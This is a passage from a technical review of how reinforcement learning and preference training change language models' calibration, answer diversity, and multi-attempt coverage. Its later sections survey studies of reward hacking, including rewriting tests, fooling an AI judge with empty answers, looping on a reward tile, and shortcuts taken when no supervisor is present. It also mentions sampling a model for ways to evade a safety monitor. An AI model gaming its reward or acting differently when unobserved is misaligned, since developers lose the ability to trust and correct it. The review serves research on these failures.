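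Ma and colleagues followed a single GRPO training run on Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows what happened to stated confidence and to confidence based on token probabilities.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 60% |
| ECE, token probability | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.80 | 0.75 |
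| ECE, stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. ECE still fell, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that overconfidence grew, using a version of ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.31 to 0.36. (By the formula they give, that number can't exceed the ordinary ECE, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins.)

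The fall in AUROC means that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended up barely better than chance. A user of the trained model gets more right answers, but the model's confidence is less help in finding the wrong ones.

### Restoring entropy during training

If the training objective pushes probability too far towards one answer, a developer can change the objective. Slocum and colleagues tested one such change, Soft Preference Learning, in four experiments. It uses separate weights for variety (α) and closeness to the reference model (β). The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers, and a ratio of 1 gives ordinary DPO.

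Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They trained versions of a supervised fine-tuned Mistral model with different ratios and measured the probabilities each version gave to the letters A to D. DPO made calibration worse than in the starting model. Raising the ratio reduced calibration error, and at high enough ratios the models were better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. Ratios slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and calibration over DPO.

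This supports the claim that low entropy caused the overconfidence, but it doesn't show that developers need the new method to fix it. When the answer is a single letter, a temperature on whole answers is almost the same as ordinary sampling temperature, and Slocum and colleagues accept that ordinary temperature corrects this kind of overconfidence well. Matching raters also doesn't guarantee calibration about facts. At α = 1, the ideal model gives an answer as often as people prefer it, so if 90% of raters prefer a false answer, the model gives it 90% of the time.

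The advantage over ordinary temperature should appear in longer answers, which two of the other experiments examined. In one, Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model on human preference data and drew 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature in all nine pairings. In six, it beat every sampling method they tried, including methods that discard unlikely tokens. Its quality still declined as diversity rose, but its answers never became mostly nonsense, whereas DPO's did at high temperatures.

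In another experiment, the models gave 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and an AI judge rated each answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 produced about as wide a spread of stances as DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and both spreads were wider than ordinary DPO's. The judge rated one largely garbled answer from the high-temperature DPO model as strong agreement, so some of that model's apparent variety was probably noise.

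The remaining experiment used mathematics problems, with up to 128 attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once. The hard grade-school problems are ones that another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
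| Grade-school, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Grade-school, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Grade-school, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Grade-school, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| Competition, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

Extra variety helped mainly on hard problems with many attempts, and it lowered accuracy on easy problems with one attempt. It also helped slightly on easy competition problems with 128 attempts, where DPO at a temperature of 1.1 solved 94.5%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary DPO. The best ratio differed between the two datasets. At a ratio of 1.2, Soft Preference Learning did best on hard competition problems but worse than DPO on hard grade-school ones. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard grade-school problems and Soft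 Preference Learning did best on the hard competition problems.

### Training the stated probability instead

A developer could instead let the samples agree and train the model to state an accurate probability next to its answer. Damani and colleagues do this by subtracting a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability q and the result, from the usual reward:

$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

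where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.40 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45, and stating 70% earns 0.49, the maximum. An accurately stated probability p always earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

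Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares the stated confidences on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
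|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on HotpotQA is exactly the gap between 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, and the AUROC is at chance. A model would get these scores if it stated about 100% confidence for nearly every answer. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which is true on the other datasets, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell because accuracy rose.

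The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. With the reward but without that reasoning, the ECE was still only 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary model with the reasoning added. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

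Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in one reward lowers accuracy. In their tests, the method of Damani and colleagues reached 56.5% on the five mathematics benchmarks, against 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. But the ordinary GRPO model also fell to 57.4% when prompted to state its confidence, so most of the gap may come from the prompt. Ma and colleagues' method applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and a calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It reached 60.8%, with an ECE of 0.13.

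That method sets the target for the model's stated confidence partly from the share of its eight attempts at a problem that were right, so it relies on the variety that reward training tends to remove. If all eight attempts agree, the share is 0 or 1. The reward is the negative of the absolute gap between the stated confidence and its target, so on a set of problems of which the model gets 70% right, stating 100% would then earn more on average than stating 70%. The experiments don't show this causing a serious problem. Removing the share from the target raised the ECE only to 0.14, though it lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

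Stated confidence can also collapse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often begin this training with their stated probabilities concentrated in a narrow range. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely tries 60%, so training has few chances to reinforce the lower figure. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidences, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout that produces the confidence directly, without sampling, and reports gains in accuracy and calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also improved both in two Qwen mathematics models.

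Training the model's stated probability therefore repairs much of the damage on questions with checkable answers, provided they resemble the training questions. It doesn't make the samples more varied, because giving the most likely answer every time still earns the highest expected reward. If the samples all agree, semantic entropy remains uninformative. This matters most on unfamiliar questions, where the stated probability is least reliable and an independent check would be most useful. When samples still differ, the stated probabilities can improve a vote. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than counting all votes equally.

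### When different answers don't mean doubt

Repeated answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" should differ only if the model is unsure, but answers to "Think of a food" can also differ because many foods would do. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses semantic entropy on prompts of the second type to measure whether a model has settled on a topic before it writes its first word. The calculation is the same, but a low value on these prompts doesn't indicate confidence in a fact.

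Confusing the two leads to mistakes in both directions. A model that names four true side effects of a drug equally often has a semantic entropy of 2 bits and is never wrong, so a detector of made-up answers might flag it. The Conjecture researchers mostly compared models on requests for random numbers. On one prompt, a model fine-tuned on highly rated answers favoured 97 while an RLHF model didn't, but they saw no consistent pattern across prompts. Since a random number can't be incorrect, those results concern variety and don't conflict with the GPT-4 curves.

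Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use "calibration" to describe how a model spreads probability over valid ways to continue a text, which they say isn't directly related to confidence. A model has order calibration if every valid next token is more likely than every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. For a request to name a random US state, "New" should get 8% of the probability, because four of the 50 states begin with it, and "Ohio" should get 2%.

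Failures of both kinds appeared across 14 models. When asked for a random state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly ranked valid tokens above invalid ones. A sampler that knew only how many tokens were valid at each step achieved full validity and diversity, so the fault lay in how unevenly the model spread its probability. When models had to produce random numbers whose sum stayed under a limit, even that sampler fell short, because the ranking mixed valid and invalid tokens. Raising the temperature helps little in such cases, since much of the extra probability goes to invalid answers.

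These tests assume that all valid answers are equally good, which is reasonable for random states but doubtful for most advice. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also don't identify which stage of training causes the problem. But their results show a loss of diversity that better-calibrated confidence can't fix. When they repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, it nearly always answered Valparaíso, Chile. The model could state with 100% confidence that Valparaíso is a city and be perfectly calibrated, yet never name another one.

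## Does a narrowed model miss solutions it could have found?

Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. Another model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@16 is $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%, and it overtakes the consistent model at the fourth attempt. The consistent model is better for someone who will use whatever answer comes back, while the other is better for someone with a hard problem, time for many attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer. If post-training makes models more like the consistent one, it can raise their accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems they can solve in many attempts.

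### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long dispute with their findings on mathematics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

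A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did on 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the result on these problems.

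They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones, and that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can do. The averages don't establish such a bound. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the average showed only the loss.

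*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning reduces coverage when supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model still in pre-training, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. But the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested lost coverage even without supervised fine-tuning, so 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss in the pre-training experiment.

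### Agents that always succeed or always fail

Mathematics and programming are common in the text that base models learn from, so these models may already be able to solve such problems in several ways. Using software tools over many steps is much rarer in that text, and one might expect post-training to teach it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of base and post-trained models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

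Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks. In BFCL, the model must call software functions over several turns of conversation. In WebShop, it must search a simulated shop and buy a product that fully matches a request. ACEBench also tests tool use, though only 20 of the 770 tasks in this study were multi-turn agent tasks.

The table shows the WebShop results for the largest Gemma model, which has 31 billion parameters. (The pass@1 figures come from a separate run with 32 attempts per task.)

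| Gemma-4-31B on WebShop | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 18% | 40% |
| pass@128 | 88% | 56% |
| Tasks solved on every attempt | 0% | 26% |
| Tasks solved on some attempts | 88% | 30% |
| Tasks never solved | 12% | 44% |

Post-training more than doubled success on a single attempt, but it also pushed tasks towards being solved either every time or never, where a retry changes nothing. From about the third attempt, the base model had solved more tasks. Of the 500 tasks, the base model solved 165 that the post-trained model never solved, while the post-trained model solved only seven that the base model never solved.

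Oh and colleagues summarise such changes in a single number. With m as the average of pass@1 to pass@(K − 1), each model's score for a budget of K attempts is

$$S=\frac{\text{pass@}K-m}{1-\text{pass@}1}.$$

The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's S. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage. S measures how late a model's first success comes, averaged over the tasks it fails on its first attempt. With 128 attempts, a task first solved on the second attempt adds less than 0.01, one first solved on the last attempt adds 1, and one never solved adds nothing. A model that succeeds sooner therefore has a lower S, even if it solves more tasks. On BFCL, post-training raised the coverage of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 47% to 74%, yet the tax was still positive,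 at 0.075. The 31-billion-parameter model lost 32 percentage points of coverage on WebShop, but its tax was only 0.036.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax combines lost coverage with faster success. They also report pass@128 for every pair, and those results are more mixed. In the table, "clearly ahead" means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

| Benchmark | Base model clearly ahead | No clear difference | Post-trained model clearly ahead |
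|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| WebShop | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 11 | 13 |

In nine of the 36 cases with a positive tax, the post-trained model solved clearly more tasks. Model size explains part of the variation. The smallest base models often couldn't write a valid tool call, so post-training gave them a skill they lacked. On average, the largest base models in each family overtook their post-trained versions at about 22 attempts, while the smallest never did.

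### How fair was the comparison?

The base and post-trained models used different scaffolds, the prompts and software that connect a model to its tools. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a plain-text prompt that explained the tools, plus software that turned their replies into tool calls. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up. The researchers wanted to use each model as someone would in practice, but BFCL results depend largely on the scaffold. Six of the eight base models they tested with the standard set-up scored zero on BFCL. Post-trained Gemma-4-31B solved 83% of BFCL tasks within 32 attempts with the standard set-up, and 21.5% with the base models' scaffold.

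On WebShop, the scaffold explains little of the gap between the base and post-trained versions of the same model. With the base models' scaffold, the post-trained version solved 54% of tasks within 32 attempts, compared with 78% for the base model.

Oh and colleagues also switched off thinking mode, in which some post-trained models reason at length before acting. They did this to avoid giving those models more computation per attempt, but it meant testing them without a skill that post-training had developed. Turning thinking mode on for two models improved their accuracy and coverage on BFCL, although the base models still caught up after many attempts.

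Sampling at a higher temperature can recover some of the lost coverage. For the largest model in each family, it usually raised pass@k at large k but never improved pass@1, and it had little effect on Gemma-4-31B. The study can't identify which stage of post-training caused the losses, because the developers haven't disclosed their data or full methods.

### Training that widens coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems a model could solve in many attempts on some tasks and increased it on others. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems in a single attempt (pass@1) but fewer within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). On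 BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one programming benchmark, coverage moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus code.

A language model also identified the strategy behind each answer. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average against 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time is missing from 16 samples 72% of the time.

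Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can grow without any new strategy. If a base model finds the right approach to a problem once in 2,000 attempts, it has a 40% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 1% makes success almost certain, while training that makes the approach ten times rarer than in the base model lowers the chance to 5%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise cautions that pass rates at large k are an imperfect measure of the reasoning a model can produce.

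*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, makes a stronger claim that reinforcement learning adds capabilities. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an openly released model, to search large document collections. After three rounds of training, the model's best of two attempts at a biomedical report-writing task scored higher than the original model's best of 16. In a separate run on questions about identifying a person or thing from several clues, the trained model solved, at least some of the time, 37.2% of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. No question went from always solved to never solved.

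Part of that improvement would have occurred without training. A question with a 3% success rate fails 16 times in a row 61% of the time, and then has a 39% chance of at least one success in the next 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts is also well below the number at which many of Yue and colleagues' base models caught up with their trained versions. GLM 4.5 Air had already been through post-training, so the result shows that more training can widen the range of questions an assistant can solve, but not that the final model covers more than its base model would.

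*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does compare with base models, and it changes the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average probability p of solving a problem. This method, MaxRL, aims instead at the average of log p, which equals

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

If p is the model's success rate on a problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so raising log p raises pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. The same small gain in p also counts for more on a hard problem. With 16 attempts per problem, it counts about seven times as much when p is 1% as when p is 50%. The change takes one line of code, which divides each problem's update by its success rate.

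The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL beat both the base model and GRPO on pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO lost coverage at large k, as in earlier studies. To reach the same coverage, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL, assuming a perfect checker. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage, at least in small models. But like ordinary reinforcement learning, MaxRL doesn't reward variety among correct methods.

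Another remedy changes how the model samples during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that sharpening helps on easy prompts, while training needs to preserve the model's entropy on borderline ones. Oh and colleagues apply a similar idea by raising the temperature on tasks that a model keeps failing and lowering it on those it has mastered. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, ordinary training raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 21% to 47% but cut its pass@128 from 77% to 55%. With the adjusted temperatures, pass@1 reached 61% and pass@128 was 70%, recovering most of the lost coverage.

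### Early successes decide what training can find

The results might differ because reinforcement learning has to sample a success before it can reinforce one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a puzzle world where the researchers controlled everything a model had learned beforehand. A key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on millions of these games and varied how often the games showed a player switching tools in time.

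They then applied GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the group teaches nothing. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. For M groups of N attempts, each with a chance q of winning this way, the expected number of successful groups is

$$M\left[1-(1-q)^N\right].$$

The expected number of successful groups predicted which training runs learned to switch. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had even odds, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor. For example, if q is 1%, 6,400 attempts produce about 63 successful groups when split into groups of four, but only 23 when split into groups of 256.

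When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead reduced its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The researchers repeated the experiment at the one-in-232 level with four to eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. A model that seems unable to learn a behaviour may therefore only need more attempts.

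In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine test rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from its successes on other rules. This weakens the idea that reinforcement learning can improve only the particular solutions a base model already samples.

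The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers haven't yet run the test on a real pre-trained model. The mechanism is likely to be more general, because any method that learns from its own successes needs some successes to learn from. It is also a reason to preserve variety before reinforcement learning begins, since later training may eliminate a useful approach that fine-tuning has made very rare.

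### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In 2026, AI systems solved some famous open problems in mathematics that had defeated experts for decades. Oh and colleagues cite a technical report by OpenAI, *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes* (2026), on the Millennium Prize Problem about how the equations of fluid flow behave. If post-training had left models with only routine solutions, they should have done badly on such problems, so whatever narrowing these models went through, they could still find solutions that people had missed.

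A list of solved problems can't show whether the models also lost solutions. Finding out would require giving a base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts, and counting the failures as well as the successes. The newer systems differ from older ones in more than their reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which part of their training made the proofs possible. Oh and colleagues suggest that one unusual attempt that works may be enough to solve a famous open problem. That is plausible, but a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.

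Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for a model that rarely succeeds, because one correct proof is enough and software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean.

### Unusual plans and the need for a checker

Missed solutions matter for alignment because a model can follow its instructions and still serve its user poorly. People often want the plan that best serves their aims, and they may not know that a better one exists. Suppose a charity asks for ways to cut delivery costs without dismissing its drivers. If every answer proposes fewer routes, the charity may never consider sharing vans with another organisation. Similarly, if someone testing a safety monitor samples a model a hundred times and gets the same three ways to evade it, a fourth way goes untested. These examples extrapolate from the coverage studies, which used tasks with checkable outcomes.

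Greater coverage helps only if someone can pick out the good attempt. Suppose 5% of a model's plans are good. A sample of 128 plans would almost certainly contain at least one good plan, and on average about six. Choosing one at random still gives a 5% chance of success, and a majority vote would probably favour a common bad plan. A checker that accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones would pass about six of each, so about half the plans it passed would be bad. Coverage also counts attempts that merely fool the checker, which matters for the discovery of reward hacks.

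Retries can also be expensive. Each attempt in WebShop ends in a simulated purchase, and a real shopper can't let an agent buy 128 products to get the right one. For that shopper, the post-trained Gemma model's 40% success rate on one attempt is more useful than the base model's 88% over 128 attempts, and its consistency is an advantage.

When a task is easy to retry and a checker exists, a developer can use both the base model and the post-trained one. Oh and colleagues made 32 trial attempts per task with each model and used the results to choose which one should continue. On WebShop, this raised the pass@128 of the largest models by 13.6 percentage points over using the post-trained versions alone. Recovering lost solutions this way requires access to the base model and a reliable way to score the trials.

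## Does less exploration hide reward hacks or prevent them?

A model that tries fewer approaches to a problem also finds fewer ways to earn reward without solving it. Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, the varied behaviour a model tries during training to find what earns reward. Some of that behaviour may be reward hacks, as when a coding model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

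One argument for less variety is that it makes training safer, because reward can only reinforce a hack that the model tries. The opposing argument is that variety also lets the model find the honest strategy, and lets developers see a flaw in the reward while they can still fix it.

### What a few thousand tests can reveal

The formula for pass@k also gives the chance of seeing at least one hack in repeated tests. A hack that occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 test runs. If training makes the same hack 100 times rarer, that chance falls to about 3%, and the developer would need roughly 300,000 runs to raise it to 95% again.

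Over a million tasks after release, the rarer hack is expected to occur 10 times instead of 1,000. This is clearly better if each hack is a nuisance. But if one hack can destroy a company's records, ten unexpected hacks may be worse than a more common hack that the developer would almost certainly have found and fixed before release. The rate may also rise, since users write prompts that the tests didn't include, and further training can make the hack more common.

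Training produces many more attempts than most tests do. A small run of 300 steps with 256 attempts per step produces 76,800 attempts, so a hack that occurs once in 100,000 attempts has about a 54% chance of appearing at least once, though the developer still has to notice it.

### How a rare hack takes hold

One appearance is rarely enough for training to reinforce a hack. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket. The researchers predicted which of 14 worthless patterns the model would exploit first from each pattern's exposure:

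$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a,$$

where N is the number of attempts per training step, p is how often the model produces the pattern before training, and a is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that the model produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the first should take hold sooner even though the judge rejects it more often.

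The model almost never produced these patterns by itself. Before training, they made up 19 of 174,760 answers. In a run against a judge with known flaws, they appeared five times in 76,800 attempts and never became common. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

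This supports the idea that narrowness can protect a model from a flaw in its reward, but the protection is specific to each hack. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, a different one took hold 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. The company, which sells reinforcement learning services, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including an arbitrary word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 48% by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack down but doesn't prevent it. (All the starting rates it reports are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest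 on a single story.)

The two results are compatible because their conditions differed. The starting rate for "Tuesday" was about 25 times the rate at which the worthless answers appeared in the unaltered model's run, "Tuesday" was rewarded every time, and the learning rate was 100 times as high. With unlimited training, any hack with a nonzero probability would probably turn up often enough to matter. But real training runs end, and a developer can't easily tell whether a hack is too rare to take hold or just needs more time.

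Sampling more attempts also helps a model discover reward hacks sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes and noted when hacks made up at least half of a model's attempts. Raising the number of attempts per problem could make this happen earlier. A hack with a 0.1% probability per attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64. However, the timing didn't depend only on how often a model hacked before training. Some models that started with more hacking took longer to reach that point, and the order of the problems and the learning rate also mattered.

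### Honest success as competition

Exploration can also slow hacking, because honest solutions compete with hacks for reinforcement. GRPO, the training method in many of these experiments, scores each attempt against others at the same problem. For groups of eight, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of a rewarded attempt as

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where q is the share of the group that earns the reward. If a hack is the only rewarded attempt, its advantage is 2.5. If five honest attempts also succeed, it is 0.5, so the hack gets much less reinforcement.

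Their results fit this calculation. In 12 pairs of experiments comparing hard problems with easy ones, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Prime Intellect found that its planted word spread fastest when the official task was nearly impossible, and slowest when the model could still improve at the task. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did, possibly because correct attempts became scarce once only hard problems remained. Orderings chosen with their simulator delayed hacking by 97% on average.

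Variety should therefore reduce hacking when it helps a model solve hard problems honestly, but if it only adds more kinds of failure, fewer honest solutions compete with hacks for reward. None of these experiments varied output diversity by itself, so they don't show which effect is larger in ordinary training.

### Settling on the first strategy that pays

A model may also hack because it settles on an exploit before it has tried the intended strategy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small maps designed in 2017 to study unsafe behaviour. Some maps have both an observed reward, which the model receives during training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

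In Boat Race, the model should complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping on and off one tile. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and all of them settled on stepping back and forth. Before training, the models scored poorly on both observed reward and lap completion, with no comparable gap between the two. The table compares the larger trained models with a much larger model that completed laps without training on the task.

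| Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | 24 | 48 |

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a failure of exploration. The models could read the map and find the nearest source of reward immediately, so they never sampled a full lap. But their own figures suggest that sampling one might not have helped much. Completing laps earned the larger model an observed reward of 24, barely more than the exploit's 22, so training would have had little reason to prefer laps. (The paper estimates the highest possible observed reward at about 50, but it took that figure from the original benchmark and used a different limit on episode length.)

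In another environment, Absent Supervisor, exploration seems even less likely to help. The model can take a shortcut to its goal, which lowers its observed reward only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe route, so finding the safe route wouldn't make training favour it. Prompting the model to look for unexplored areas delayed the exploit, but the model still adopted the shortcut after finding it.

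The best evidence for lock-in comes from Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. Most of the trained models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. That ended the episode quickly and lost less reward than wandering around, so training reinforced it. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs reached the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. The intended strategy earned much more than walking into the water, and a model that sampled it could learn it. The researchers compared only four attempts at a time, which leaves few chances to see an unusual strategy, and they didn't report trying larger groups.

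### Different words, same strategy

The standard remedy for too little exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. Çağatan and Zhao tried two strengths. At 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits as before. At 0.1, training broke down and the models wrote incoherent text.

The bonus acts on one token at a time, but a strategy is a sequence of choices that have to fit together. Suppose completing a lap takes eight forward moves in a row, and the model chooses forward 10% of the time at each step. It would complete a lap about once in 100 million attempts. If a bonus raises the chance of moving forward to 30%, the model still succeeds only about once in 15,000 attempts, and it makes many more pointless moves. A model that decides at the start to attempt a lap 10% of the time, and then keeps to its decision, succeeds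 in 10% of attempts. It explores laps far more often than the original model, even though its first choice is equally random.

The extra entropy can also come from wording alone. A model that writes "I'll step back", "returning to the previous tile" and "one move left" has varied its tokens but repeated the same exploit.

Other methods are designed to reward more useful kinds of variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy can't distinguish many correct strategies from many wrong answers, and proposes counting only the spread among answers that the checker accepts. That makes sense if the checker is reliable, but a flawed checker also accepts hacks, so the method could encourage a variety of hacks. Models can also hack the diversity bonus itself. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard problems, being different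 is much easier than being correct, so it caps the bonus and gives it only to correct answers.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats variety as a rational response to not knowing the right reward, and trains with a range of possible reward functions. In principle, this could discourage a hack that works under only one of them, though it wouldn't help with a flaw they all share.

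### When the hack is out of reach

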